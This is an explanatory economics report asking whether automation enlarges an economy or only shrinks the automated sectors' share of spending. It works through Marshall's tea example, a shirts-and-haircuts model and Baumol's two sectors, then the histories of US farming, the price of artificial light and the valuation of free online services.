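# Does automation make an economy bigger? How the value of goods falls as they become plentiful

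## What it means for an economy to grow, and the argument that automation only removes parts of it

Automation means having machines or software do a task that people did before. In the usual account, the same workforce then produces more, so the economy grows and people on average get richer. Sceptics accept that automation makes particular goods abundant but doubt that this does much to grow the economy or make people richer. They argue that once anyone can have a good, it becomes too cheap to make up much of the economy, people stop prizing it, and income flows to whatever is still scarce, such as houses in desirable streets or other people's attention. On this view, automation removes parts of the economy one after another and adds little.

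The dispute confuses three questions that can have different answers: whether output rises, whether the automated part shrinks as a share of spending, and whether people come to value the goods less. A few concepts, most of them from the nineteenth century, distinguish these questions.

### Price and benefit

Economists measure the size of an economy by its gross domestic product, or GDP. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, in its glossary entry *Gross domestic product (GDP)*, defines this as the value of the final goods and services that the country produces. Counting only final goods avoids double counting, so a loaf of bread counts but the flour in it is not counted again. To add up different goods, such as loaves and haircuts, statisticians multiply each quantity by its price. At current prices, the total could rise merely because prices rose. For comparisons over time they therefore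 compute real GDP, which uses prices as weights and changes only when quantities change. A good's spending share is the fraction of all spending that goes to it.

A thing's price is a poor guide to how much good it does people. Adam Smith gave the best-known example in *Of the Origin and Use of Money*, a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). He wrote that nothing is more useful than water, yet it buys almost nothing, while a diamond has almost no use but buys a great deal.

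William Stanley Jevons, in *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871), explained why water is cheap and diamonds are expensive by separating the total benefit of a good from the benefit of a little more of it. A quart of water a day keeps a person alive, and several gallons allow for cooking and washing, but another gallon after that is worth almost nothing and may even be a nuisance. Economists now call what one more unit is worth to the person who gets it its marginal value, and price follows marginal value. Every gallon sells at the same price, and nobody pays more for the last gallon than it is worth to them, so where water is plentiful, even the quart that keeps its buyer alive is cheap. Diamonds are scarce, so the last one sold still goes to someone who values it highly, and the price stays high.

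Satiation is the point beyond which more of a good gives its user almost no added benefit. Jevons thought people reach it soon with food, water and air, but that the desire for things of taste, science or curiosity has hardly any limit.

In *Principles of Economics* (1890), Alfred Marshall defined consumer's surplus as the difference between what people would have paid for a good and what they did pay. His example is a man buying tea. The first pound in a year is worth 20 shillings to him, the second 14, and the next five 10, 6, 4, 3 and 2. At a price of 2 shillings a pound, he buys all seven for 14 shillings. Together they are worth 59 shillings to him, so his surplus is 45 shillings.

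| Price per pound | Pounds bought | Spent in the year | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20s. | 1 | 20s. | 0 |
| 14s. | 2 | 28s. | 6s. |
| 10s. | 3 | 30s. | 14s. |
| 6s. | 4 | 24s. | 26s. |
| 4s. | 5 | 20s. | 34s. |
| 3s. | 6 | 18s. | 39s. |
| 2s. | 7 | 14s. | 45s. |

As the price of tea falls, spending on it climbs to 30 shillings and then drops by more than half, while the benefit to the buyer keeps rising. Whether spending rises or falls depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. A price cut raises spending when elasticity is above one and lowers it when elasticity is below one.

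The economist Philip Trammell states the same condition in terms of marginal value in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. If doubling the supply of a good halves its marginal value, spending on it stays the same, and if marginal value drops by more than half, spending falls. People eventually spend less on any good that can give them only a finite amount of satisfaction, however much of it they have. Marshall's man spends less on tea at 2 shillings than at 20, and he is far better off. So a shrinking share of spending is not, by itself, evidence that people get less from a good.

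### How growth adds up

The growth of real GDP is an average of the growth in each good's quantity, weighted by spending shares:

growth of real GDP = sum over all goods of (spending share × growth in quantity)

The formula follows from holding prices fixed. The change in total output is then the sum of each good's price times the change in its quantity. Dividing that sum by total spending makes each good's contribution equal to its share of spending times its percentage growth.

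Real GDP cannot fall unless the quantity of something falls. A good with a shrinking share of the economy still adds to growth as long as people get more of it, but its contribution becomes small. Diane Coyle's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) puts electricity generation at about 2% of UK GDP and printing at 0.5%. On those figures, a 10% rise in electricity output would add roughly 0.2% to the British economy, and a 10% rise in printing about 0.05%, although the country could hardly function without either. Coyle expects AI to become indispensable too, and then to stop driving growth.

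The formula doesn't specify which year's prices to use for the shares. When relative prices change, last year's prices and this year's give different answers, and neither is wrong. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Estimating Methods* gives an example in which people buy 10 apples at 20 cents and 30 oranges at 10 cents in year one, then 20 apples at 25 cents and 20 oranges at 20 cents in year two. They buy 40 pieces of fruit in both years. Yet at year-one prices the quantity of fruit grows by 20%, because people have swapped oranges for apples and an apple is worth two oranges. At year-two prices, when an apple is worth only a quarter more than an orange, it grows by 6%. The official method takes the geometric mean of the two (the Fisher index), which here gives 12.7%, and then links the yearly results into a chain to keep the weights from getting far out of date.

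Growth measured at old prices is usually higher than growth measured at new prices. Landefeld and Parker explain in *BEA's Chain Indexes, Time Series, and Measures of Long-Term Economic Growth* (1997) that goods whose output grows fast tend to become relatively cheaper, so old prices give them too much weight. With automation, the order can reverse, as a small example shows.

### Shirts and haircuts

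Suppose an economy has a hundred workers who each produce one item a day, making 50 shirts and 50 haircuts in all. Each item sells for $1, so daily output is worth $100. Then a machine lets a shirt worker make ten shirts a day, while a haircut takes as long as before. If workers in both trades earn the same and competition keeps prices down to cost, a shirt now sells for 10 cents and a haircut still sells for $1. What happens to the economy depends on what people want and on redeployment, the movement of displaced workers into other productive work.

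Suppose first that people want shirts and haircuts in equal numbers. About 9 workers then make 91 shirts, and the other 91 give 91 haircuts. Both quantities have grown by 82%, so the economy has grown by 82% whichever prices one uses to measure it. People now spend $9 of every $100 on shirts, down from $50.

Now suppose nobody wants more than 50 shirts. Five workers can make them, so the other 45 become hairdressers, and haircuts rise from 50 to 95. At the old prices, output rises 45%, from $100 to $145. At the new prices, it rises 82%, from $55 to $100, and shirts fall to 5% of spending. The whole gain comes from the 90% increase in haircuts, which have half the weight at old prices and ten-elevenths at new prices. The old prices give the lower figure here because all the growth is in the good that became relatively expensive. The Fisher index would put growth at 62%.

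Finally, suppose that nobody wants more than 50 shirts and the 45 displaced workers find nothing else to do. The economy still makes 50 shirts and 50 haircuts, so real output is unchanged.

| | Shirts | Haircuts | Growth at old prices | Growth at new prices | Shirts' share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machine | 50 | 50 | | | 50% |
| People want equal numbers | 91 | 91 | 82% | 82% | 9% |
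| 50 shirts are enough; displaced workers cut hair | 50 | 95 | 45% | 82% | 5% |
| 50 shirts are enough; displaced workers stay idle | 50 | 50 | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| People keep half their spending on shirts | 500 | 50 | 450% | 82% | 50% |

Shirts have the same 9% share in an economy that grew by 82% and in one that did not grow at all, so the share alone does not show whether an economy grew. Automation merely removed a part of the economy in only one row of the table, where 45 people are idle because they were not redeployed. The last row, in which elasticity is exactly one, shows that the share need not fall.

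Even if no new work appeared, the hundred workers could divide the remaining work equally. Each would work 55% of the old hours, and they could all have the same shirts and haircuts as before. Real GDP would be flat, and everyone would have more free time. Output would fall only if something else went wrong. In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas describes the kind of model in which output falls because the owners of the machines have all they want and the people who want more have no income.

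A second machine that again makes shirt workers ten times as productive adds much less to the economy than the first. If people want equal numbers of shirts and haircuts, output of each rises from 91 to 99, or 9%. If 50 shirts are enough, growth is under 5%. However good the machines get, the hundred workers can never give more than a hundred haircuts a day. The cause of this slowing growth is the Baumol effect, in which goods and services whose productivity lags rise in relative price and take a larger share of spending.

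In his lecture *Capitalism in the age of robots*, Adair Turner (2018) uses an economy of this sort to make the sceptical case. A hundred farmers find a way for fifty of them to grow the same amount of food. If the other fifty make cars and washing machines as productively as the remaining farmers grow food, the productivity of the whole economy doubles, and the same gain can then be repeated in the factories. If the farmers want only domestic servants, the other fifty do work that nobody can speed up. Total output then rises by less, and each further advance in farming adds less than the one before.

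In Turner's bleakest version, 25 of the 50 turn to crime and the other 25 join the police to stop them. Nobody is better off, but GDP still rises because national accountants generally leave crime out and count policing at what it costs.

Turner concludes that measured growth slows as technology speeds up, which is a weaker claim than saying the economy shrinks. In his illustration, if the share of workers in jobs that resist automation rose from 10% to 20% over 25 years while productivity elsewhere grew at 2% a year, average productivity growth across the economy would be 1.6%. At that rate, output per worker would still rise by nearly half over the period.

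### The sceptical argument in four steps

Writers who reach quite different conclusions supply the parts of the sceptical argument. At full strength it goes like this:

1. Automation makes a good plentiful.
2. The good's price falls, and its share of spending falls too.
3. Its social value falls as well.
4. Income and rivalry move to whatever stays scarce.

The first two claims are close to arithmetic, but they depend on two conditions. First, the price follows the cost down only if sellers compete. Turner imagines a set of wonder drugs that let everyone live in good health to a hundred. Under patent they would add a great deal to GDP at current prices, and once the patents lapsed they would make up a sliver of it, though people would be just as healthy. Second, a good's share of GDP falls only if elasticity is below one. Satiation makes that likely in the end for most things people eat,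 wear or drive, but how soon it happens for a given good has to be measured, and for a new good the answer may be decades away.

A good's social value is different from its market value, which is the price it sells for. Social value comes from what owning the good signals, or from other people not having it, rather than from its usefulness. Imas borrows an example from the critic Dave Hickey, that nobody buys an Armani suit as a better way to keep warm. A good with no social value can still lose nearly all its market value. Salt, for example, is cheap, and no one enjoys it less because the neighbours have some.

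Marshall's tea example shows the difference in numbers. When the price drops, the man buys more, but his schedule of what he would pay for each pound stays the same, so his surplus can only grow. Suppose instead that he valued tea partly because the rest of the street could not afford it. At 2 shillings a pound the whole street drinks tea, and every figure in his schedule drops. If each halves, he buys five pounds and his surplus is 17 shillings instead of 45. If each drops by two-thirds, he buys four pounds and his surplus is about 9 shillings, less than the 14 he had when tea cost 10 shillings a pound. Statisticians record growth because he buys more tea than he did then, even though he is worse off.

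This is the most interesting possibility in the sceptical argument, and no formula can settle it. It depends on how much of a good's value was social to begin with, and how much of that social value remains when everyone has the good. Marshall complained of a growing appetite for wealth as a means of display, and he would have expected the social part to be more than trivial for clothes and furniture. It is hard to see how it could be large for insulin.

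Spending shares add up to 100%, so if the share spent on shirts shrinks, the share spent on other things must grow, but which things is an open question. Turner expects much of the money to go to rivalry. He argues that people naturally compete for status, and that even those who would rather not must compete if they want a well-placed house. Such a house is a positional good, meaning its value to its owner depends on how it compares with what others have. Trammell lists other contests, including lawsuits, marketing and military spending, and points out that they need not absorb ever more income. If extra lawyers stop affecting the verdict once both sides have plenty, the share spent on law will eventually fall. Spending has no such limit in a war that the bigger spender always wins.

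Where people spend the money they save on shirts matters for growth because the formula includes a quantity term. If they spend it on haircuts, there are more haircuts. If they use it to outbid one another for fifty seaside plots, the price of the plots rises but their number does not, so the plots add nothing to real growth. People might also spend the money on products that do not exist yet, as Jevons's view that wants for things of taste and curiosity are unlimited would suggest. The full sceptical conclusion requires both a large loss of social value and a shift of spending into things whose supply cannot be increased, and each needs evidence.

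This report covers eight cases. Farming has the longest record of rising output and a falling share of the economy. Artificial light, along with free online services, has perhaps the widest gap between what people gained and what they paid. The United States since 1950 allows an estimate of how much growth came from automation. Diamonds and art prints concern social value, homes and university places concern rivalry over a fixed supply, and live performance concerns whether people will pay for human work when machines can do it. A fully automated island, which exists only in economic models, is the extreme case of idle workers. Generative AI since 2023 is the one case still under way. For each case, the questions are what happened to output, price, spending and the benefit people got.

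## Farming: more food, a smaller share of the economy

About 64% of American workers farmed in 1850, 41% in 1900 and 1.9% in 2000, when the country had more than three times as many people to feed as in 1900. *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy* (Dimitri, Effland and Conklin, 2005) compiles the official series on workers and GDP. The figures on farms come from a table by the US agriculture department's Economic Research Service.

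| | 1900 | 1930 | 1945 | 1970 | 2000–02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming's share of workers | 41% | 21.5% | 16% | 4% | 1.9% |
| Farming's share of GDP | | 7.7% | 6.8% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Millions of farms | 5.7 | 6.3 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Acres in a typical (mean) farm | 146 | 151 | 195 | 376 | 441 |

*Unpacking the Agricultural Black Box* (Pardey and Alston, 2021) reports that farming's share of U.S. GDP fell from 17.4% in 1910 to 0.8% in 2018, even though farm output grew over that period. It also reports that one in three Americans lived on a farm in 1916, compared with one in 72 in 2017.

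Most of this came from machines, chemicals and better breeds. American farmers relied on 21.6 million work animals in 1900. By 1960 they had 4.7 million tractors and 3 million horses and mules. Dimitri and colleagues report that agricultural productivity, counting land, labour, machinery and materials together, grew by 1.9% a year between 1948 and 1999. At that rate, the same inputs yielded about 2.6 times as much food in 1999 as in 1948.

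Manufacturing productivity grew more slowly, at 1.3% a year. If farmers and manufacturers faced the same input costs and passed their savings on to buyers, that gap alone would have made farm goods about 26% cheaper relative to factory goods over the 51 years.

Imas uses Taiwan as his example. Workers there moved from farms to factories and then to services, as they had earlier in America.

### Why a growing sector can weigh less

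In the 1850s, the German statistician Ernst Engel found that poorer families spent a larger share of their budgets on food. This pattern, known as Engel's law, still holds within and between countries. *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2020) compares household surveys from India and the United States. Food made up 52% of the average Indian household's spending in 2007–2012, and food eaten at home made up 12% of the average American household's spending in 1999–2010.

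American farms receive only a small part of that 12%, since they produce under 1% of GDP. Most of the money goes to processing, packing, shipping and selling the food. Americans continued to care about what they ate after staples became cheap. As consumers grew richer and had less time, Dimitri and colleagues write, demand moved towards convenient, ethnic and health-related products, and later towards organic ones.

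Two mechanisms reduce food's share of spending, and an example shows the difference. A family earns $100 and buys 40 units of food at $1 each. Farmers then become twice as productive, nothing else changes, and competition halves the price of food. The family now pays $20 for its 40 units.

The price effect is the change in food's share of spending that comes from food being cheaper compared with other things, apart from the family being better off. If someone took away the $20 the family saves, it could still buy what it bought before. Food would then be $20 out of $80, or 25% of spending instead of 40%. The share falls because the family does not eat much more when food is cheap.

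The income effect is the change that comes from being richer. The family does keep its $20, and if it wants no more food, it spends the money on other things, so food's share drops from 25% to 20%.

An income effect can occur without a price effect. Suppose productivity doubles in every sector, so relative prices stay the same and the family can afford twice as much of everything. Comin and colleagues estimate that, in the average country in their data, spending on farm goods rises about 5.6% when total spending rises 10%. At that rate, doubling the family's income would raise its food spending from $40 to about $59. Farmers would sell 47% more food, but food's share would fall from 40% to 29%.

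Farmers who are no longer needed can take other jobs, as the shirt workers did when they became hairdressers, and make what the family buys with the money it saves on food.

### Baumol's two sectors

As workers move from fast-improving sectors to slow-improving ones, overall growth also changes. In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, Baumol (1967) divided the economy into a progressive sector, where output per hour rises steadily, and a sector where it hardly rises because the labour is itself the product. Teaching was one of his examples, since parents judge a school partly by how few pupils each teacher has.

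Wages in the two sectors must move roughly together, or workers would leave the one that pays less. If productivity and wages in the progressive sector both rise by 2% a year, the cost of each unit it produces stays the same. In the other sector, where productivity stays the same, the same wage growth doubles the cost of each unit in about 35 years.

Customers may respond by giving up the expensive service, as Baumol thought they were doing with hand-made pottery and the upkeep of stately homes. Or they may keep buying the two kinds of product in the same proportions. In that case workers must keep moving to the slow sector, because more hands are the only way to raise its output. Baumol derived the growth rate of total output for this case:

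growth = r / (1 + K·e^(rt))

Here r is productivity growth in the fast sector, t is the number of years, and K is the ratio of slow-sector to fast-sector workers at the start. The fraction of workers still in the fast sector is 1 / (1 + K·e^(rt)), and total growth is that fraction times r.

If the slow sector also improves a little, total growth is the slow sector's growth rate plus the same fraction of the gap between the two sectors' growth rates. The table starts with half the workers in each sector and a gap of two percentage points.

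| Year | Workers in the fast sector | Total growth: fast 2%, slow 0% | Total growth: fast 3%, slow 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 27% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 12% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| 200 | 2% | 0.04% | 1.04% |

In both cases, growth slows towards the slow sector's rate. If that rate is zero, total output never quite doubles, and if it is 1%, output is nearly five times its starting level after a century. The fast sector ends up with 2% of the workers, about the same share as American farming has now, but still supplies the same proportion of all goods as it did with half the workers.

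Baumol left machinery out of his calculation for simplicity. Ngai and Pissarides (2004) included it in *Structural Change in a Multi-Sector Model of Growth*. They confirmed his results on prices and jobs, provided people do not easily substitute one product for another, but rejected his conclusion that growth fades to zero.

In their model, every sector uses machines, and the sector that makes machines keeps improving. Suppose a third of income goes to the owners of machinery and productivity in machine-making rises by 2% a year. Machinery per worker then grows by 3% a year everywhere, which adds 1% a year to output per worker even in a sector with no progress of its own. Ngai and Pissarides assume that machines help every sector to the same degree. Whether real economies have this minimum growth rate depends on how much more a teacher or a nurse can do with better equipment.

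### How much of the shift comes from being richer

Economists disagree about whether prices or incomes did more to shrink farming's share of the economy. Comin and colleagues tried to separate the two effects in the final version of their paper, published in *Econometrica* in January 2021. They used data on employment, prices and consumption since the late 1940s, with about 42 years of data for each of 39 countries, from Ghana and India to Taiwan and the United States.

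Many earlier models assume that people need a fixed minimum of food. That makes income important for poor countries, but the minimum becomes trivial as people get rich, so the income effect fades almost by construction. Comin and colleagues chose a demand system in which it need not fade. For farming it reads:

log(farm jobs ÷ factory jobs) = (1 − σ) × log(farm price ÷ factory price) + (1 − σ)(ε − 1) × log(real consumption) + a constant

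The number σ measures how readily people substitute one sector's goods for another's when prices change, and ε measures how strongly demand for a sector's goods grows with income, on a scale where factory goods are 1. The best-fitting values across all 39 countries are 0.57 for σ and about 0.02 for the ε of farm goods. For services, ε is about 1.17.

With these values, a 26% fall in farm prices relative to factory prices cuts the ratio of farm jobs to factory jobs by about 12%. Each doubling of real consumption cuts that ratio by about 25%, and American consumption per person more than doubled between 1948 and 1999.

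Comin and colleagues then measured how much income and prices each contributed to the changes that the model predicts within countries. For farming against manufacturing, income accounted for 98% and prices for 2%. For services against manufacturing, income accounted for 73%, even when they attributed the joint effect of income and prices entirely to prices. They therefore say that income effects explain over 73% of the shift between sectors. Their 2019 draft put the share at over 75%, the figure Imas quotes.

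One piece of the evidence is easy to check without the model. If low prices had driven the change, the ratio of farm to manufacturing output would have fallen in value but risen in quantity. In the data it fell in both, and the two ratios had a correlation of 0.96.

The percentages for services are less reliable than they look. Relative to factory jobs, the model accounts for 97% of the variation in farm jobs but only 57% of the variation in service jobs, and part of both figures comes from permanent differences between countries. Timo Boppart, who compared American services with everything else, found that prices and incomes mattered about equally. In Boppart's demand system, people respond less to prices as the economy grows. When Comin and colleagues fitted his system and their own to the same simulated data, his gave prices four times as much weight.

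The result is firmer for farming. Income accounted for at least 94% of the predicted change whichever sector Comin and colleagues used for comparison, and 87% when they looked only at the richer countries.

People became richer partly because tractors and factory machines raised output, and the decomposition counts that gain under the income effect. It does not show how much of the income came from automation in farming, in factories or anywhere else, so it does not establish that automation had little to do with the change. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Diego Comin's INET funded research is featured in Dartmouth News* quotes an article in which Amy Olsen calls it a flawed assessment to blame robots or trade with China for the decline of American manufacturing, because preferences mostly determine the size of sectors. That claim goes further than the decomposition allows.

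It does weaken the sceptical reading of farming's decline. If a sector shrinks mainly because people can afford more of everything, its falling share is a result of a larger economy. Automation takes away most farming jobs, but in the model farm output keeps rising for as long as the economy grows, even as farming's share approaches zero.

### How long the move took, and who paid for it

Workers took about 150 years to move out of farming, and the pace was uneven. The number of people living on farms rose until 1916, when it peaked at 32.5 million. Until then the rest of the economy was growing faster, and much of the shift could happen through farmers' children and immigrants taking other work. The large fall in the farm population came after 1940. Between 1945 and 1970 farming's share of workers fell from 16% to 4%, and the number of farms halved.

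People who stayed in farming earned little for a long time. In 1930 farming employed 21.5% of American workers but produced 7.7% of GDP, so the average farm worker produced just over a third as much, in dollars, as the average American worker. That gap gave people a reason to leave, and in ordinary times it meant their leaving could add to GDP.

Farm incomes were low during the Depression, even by the standards of the time, as Dimitri and colleagues note, but farm workers had few other jobs to move to. Farming's share of workers had been falling by about two-thirds of a percentage point a year since 1900. Between 1930 and 1945 it fell at little more than half that rate, although the number of tractors more than doubled.

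The federal government's response spread the cost to others. From 1933 it supported crop prices and restricted supply, so buyers did not get the full benefit of cheaper production. It kept some form of supply control until 1996, when it replaced the older income support with payments that did not depend on what farmers currently grew.

By 2002 the average farm household earned nearly $8,000 more than the national average, but 93% of farm households had income from work off the farm. The average also leaves out families who had already sold their farms. Counties that depended on farming once made up most of the rural economy, but by 2000 only a fifth of counties outside metropolitan areas still depended on it.

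### When many sectors change at once

Farming is a good guide to what happens to one sector when machines take over its work. It is a weaker guide to an economy in which machines take over many kinds of work at once, because displaced farm workers could move to factories and offices that still needed many people. Factories were also becoming more productive, but not fast enough to stop them from hiring, and when they later needed fewer workers, services were expanding.

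In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones study an economy in which machines gradually take over more tasks. Falling prices reduce the share of GDP that goes to automated goods, as happened with food, while each newly automated task adds to that share.

Suppose people find it hard to substitute one good for another (an elasticity of substitution of one half), machines make half of all types of goods, and there are two machines for every worker, each able to do one worker's job. Automated goods are then a third of GDP. If the number of machines doubles, their share falls to a fifth, as happened in farming. If machines also spread from half of all types of goods to three-quarters, the share rises to 69% instead.

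So the food on sale today may keep shrinking as a share of spending while machine-made goods as a whole do not. Aghion and colleagues also model a case in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Growth stays steady, the automated share of GDP levels off at about a third, and workers still receive about two-thirds of income even though they do fewer and fewer of the tasks. Aghion and colleagues add that economists do not yet know enough about how automation spreads to say which effect will be stronger.

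In all these cases, people still do some of the work. Imas describes a starker possibility that the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson consider, in which human expertise loses all its economic value and past transitions offer no guide. The nearest parallel in farming is the working horse, which had no other work to move to when tractors replaced it. Imas himself expects spending to shift to services whose buyers want a human involved, but he limits the argument mainly to rich countries, where rising incomes can pay for the shift. Countries that depend on producing commodities for richer ones could lose that work without gaining the income that moved Americans off the farm.

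## Artificial light and free online services: gains that GDP barely records

Light is harder to compare over time than bread. A loaf in 1900 was much like a loaf in 2000, but people don't buy light directly. They buy candles, gas or electricity, and the amount of light they get for their money depends on the lamp.

### What light cost

In the mid-1990s the economist William Nordhaus tried to measure the price of light. Tim Harford describes his experiments in the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*. Nordhaus burned 20 pounds of wood in an open fire and measured its light with a light meter, then did the same with a Roman lamp filled with sesame oil. The wood burned for three hours, while an eggcup of oil burned more brightly and lasted all day.

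Lumen-hours measure how much light a lamp produces over time. A candle gives off about 13 lumens, so it produces about 13 lumen-hours for every hour it burns, and a typical modern bulb produces almost 100 times as much. Once Nordhaus knew how much light a fuel yielded, he could work out what a fixed quantity of light cost and how long people had to work to pay for it.

HumanProgress' *Lighting costs near nothing now* lists his results for 1,000 lumen-hours, a little less than one modern bulb gives in an hour. That much light took 58 hours of work in the Stone Age, mostly gathering wood. It took 5.4 hours in 1800, about 13 minutes in 1900 and less than half a second in 1992.

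Two statements about light in Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* need correcting. The first, which many other writers also make, is that its "real price" fell 40,000-fold between 1800 and the 1990s. The second is that people of course did not use 40,000 times more light.

Nordhaus's series falls about 45,000-fold between 1800 and 1992, but it measures the price of light in hours of work, so it includes the rise in wages as well as the fall in the price of light. The real price (the price corrected for inflation) fell much less. Fouquet and Pearson (2012), in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, find that the British price of a million lumen-hours fell 3,200-fold, from £8,000 in 1800 to £2.50 in 2000, in 2000 prices. Official statistics show American real wages rising 13-fold from 1800 to 1992, so taking wage growth out of Nordhaus's American series leaves a fall of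 about 3,500-fold (45,000 divided by 13), close to the British figure.

Britain's total use of light rose about 40,000-fold, from 18 billion lumen-hours in 1800 to 775,000 billion in 2000. These are rough estimates. An earlier paper by the same two economists, *Seven Centuries of Energy Services* (Fouquet and Pearson, 2006), put the increase at 25,000-fold.

### From luxury to afterthought

The table uses the 2012 estimates. Its last column multiplies price by use and divides by income.

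| Year | Price of a million lumen-hours | Income per head | Light used per head, in thousand lumen-hours | Light's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | £8,000 | £1,750 | 1.1 | 0.5% |
| 1850 | £2,600 | £1,500 | 13 | 2.3% |
| 1900 | £250 | £3,200 | 255 | 2.0% |
| 1950 | £18 | £5,400 | 3,100 | 1.0% |
| 2000 | £2.50 | £17,000 | 13,000 | 0.2% |

The prices cover fuel but not lamps. The use figures divide the national total by the population, so they include shops, offices and streets as well as homes. Fouquet (2017), in *Consumer Surplus from Energy Transitions*, equates a million lumen-hours with a 100-watt bulb burning for 30 days. By that conversion, light use in 2000 was equivalent to one such bulb per person burning day and night all year.

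Between 1800 and 1850, the price of light fell by two-thirds and the share of income spent on it more than quadrupled. That share fell below its 1800 level only in the second half of the twentieth century. An economist in 1850 would have had good reason to think that making a good plentiful makes it a bigger part of the economy.

Fouquet and Pearson attribute the turn to a change in elasticity. They estimated how light use responded to prices and incomes in every 50-year window from 1715–1765 to 1958–2008, then averaged the estimates from all the windows that contained a given year. Price elasticity was about 1.2 until the 1840s, peaked at 1.7 in the 1860s, dropped below one around 1900 and was about 0.5 by 1950. The response to income changed even more. A 10% rise in income went with about 7% more light in the late eighteenth century, 33% more in the 1890s, 10% more in 1950 and 3% more in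 2000.

They suggest that a little light only helped people finish their chores. Once a household could light a room well, people could use the evening for work, study and company, and they wanted much more light as they became able to afford it. Gas made this possible for the middle classes from the 1840s, and kerosene for poorer households from the 1860s. By the mid-twentieth century, such evenings were ordinary, and extra light added less.

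The estimates are weak for windows centred on the 1850s and 1860s, where the method produced large negative income elasticities. These make no sense, and Fouquet and Pearson left them out. But the totals support the same conclusion without a statistical model. Light per head grew about 230-fold in the nineteenth century and about 50-fold in the twentieth. If use had risen in exact proportion to incomes and to the fall in price, it would have grown less than 60-fold in the nineteenth century and about 500-fold in the twentieth.

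Tsao, Waide and Saunders read the history differently. They found that one simple rule, in which light use is proportional to GDP divided by the cost of light, fits data from three centuries and six continents. That implies a constant share of spending, and Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014) quotes Tsao's figure of 0.72% of GDP for 300 years. The disagreement arises partly because their data span more than five orders of magnitude, which makes a share that moves between 0.2% and 2.3% look almost constant. That tenfold movement matters, however, for whether goods take a smaller share of spending as they become abundant.

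### How much of the gain reached the statistics

Even with perfect statistics, light could have added only a little to measured growth. Multiplying the growth in light use in each half-century by the average of light's share of spending at the start and end of that period, then adding the results, gives a total of about 15% over two centuries. Over the same two centuries, light use per person rose 12,000-fold and income per person rose nearly tenfold.

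The actual statistics record less than that, because price indexes traditionally track the prices of fuels and lamps rather than the price of light. A typical gas lamp of the late 1820s gave 130 lumen-hours per kilowatt-hour of gas. By 1916, a lamp with an incandescent mantle, a mesh that glows in the flame, gave 870. A gas price index leaves out all of this nearly sevenfold improvement.

Bresnahan and Gordon (1996) report in *Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"* that Nordhaus's price of light fell 3.6% a year relative to an index built from energy prices. Over 192 years, that compounds to roughly a thousandfold difference. Fouquet, citing Nordhaus, gives a range of 25-fold to 750-fold depending on the method.

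Nordhaus then asked how much real wages would have grown if statisticians had made similar errors across much of the economy. He sorted goods by how much technology had changed them, from food eaten at home to transport and medicine, and guessed the size of the error for each group. American real wages rose 40-fold between 1800 and 1992 on his cautious assumptions and 190-fold on his bolder ones, compared with 13-fold in the official figures.

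Bresnahan and Gordon cite a calculation by the economist Charles Hulten that makes these figures hard to believe. Disposable income per American was about $17,200 in 1991. In 1991 dollars, the official series implies an income of $1,300 in 1800, the cautious estimate implies $430, and the bold one implies $90. Nobody could have lived on what $90 a year bought in 1991. Bresnahan and Gordon suspect that the large estimates leave out diminishing returns to lumens and horsepower, and are based on present tastes rather than past ones.

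Bresnahan and Gordon compare spending $1,000 from the first Sears catalogue, of 1893, with spending it from the last, of 1993. Official indexes imply that you would need more than ten times as much money in 1993 to live as well. They think most people would say three, five or seven times, because the later catalogue has goods that nobody could buy in 1893. If so, the official indexes overstated a century of inflation by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 3, a serious error but far less than a thousandfold.

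### What people would have paid

Consumer surplus is a better guide to what people gained from light, but Fouquet had to estimate it indirectly. Everyone now buys plenty of light at a trivial price, so present-day purchases don't show how much people value the first few hours. People in the early nineteenth century bought very little light and paid a great deal for it, so their purchases do show this. Fouquet scaled these early values up for later years using the growth in income and his estimates of how demand responded to it. He joined the resulting points into a demand curve for each year and measured consumer surplus as the area between the curve and the price.

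Candles gave British consumers a surplus worth about 1% of GDP in 1800. Gaslight gave them 10% in 1900, and electric light gave them 13% in 1950, when they spent only about 1% of their income on it. The surplus then fell as a share of GDP but kept rising in real terms, from roughly £700 per person in 1950 to £1,300 in 2010, at 2000 prices. Most of the surplus comes from about the first tenth of the light people use.

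Fouquet's method assumes that people in 1830 and 1950 would have wanted light equally if they had had the same income, and he concedes that this becomes less plausible over many decades. Bresnahan and Gordon make the same objection about cars. A suburban family today would be stranded without its car, but its great-grandparents lived within walking distance of the shops and never missed having one. Valuing an invention by present habits therefore overstates what people gained from it. Night shifts and evening classes depend on artificial light in the same way.

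They also warn against the opposite mistake of judging the value of all our light by the last unit we use, which is as poor a guide here as it is for Smith's water. The light by which someone reads after dark is worth as much as ever, even though our great-grandparents would think much of our lighting wasteful. The sceptic's claim about lost social value is as weak here as it is for salt.

### Putting a price on free services

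Light became nearly free, while services such as Facebook and Wikipedia have been free to users from the start. A good with a price of zero has a spending share of zero, so it adds nothing to real GDP growth however much people use it. Economists also have no purchases from which to estimate its demand curve.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023), in *GDP-B*, propose a measure that would count such goods. The B stands for benefits, and the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* published the final version in 2025. They start from the reservation price, the lowest price at which nobody would take the good. Before Facebook existed, nobody could have it, as if its price had been at that level. Its arrival is then equivalent to a price cut from the reservation price to zero, which economists can value like any other price cut.

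To measure that cut, the researchers run choice experiments in which they offer people money to give up a service for a set time. They vary the sum to learn how many users would give it up at each price. They carry out some of the choices for real, which gives people a reason to answer honestly.

An invented example shows how such answers become a growth rate. If the average person would have to be paid $40 a month to give up a service, it is worth $480 a year to them, or 1.2% of an income of $40,000. If its value rose from zero to that level over 12 years, it added about 0.1 percentage points a year to growth.

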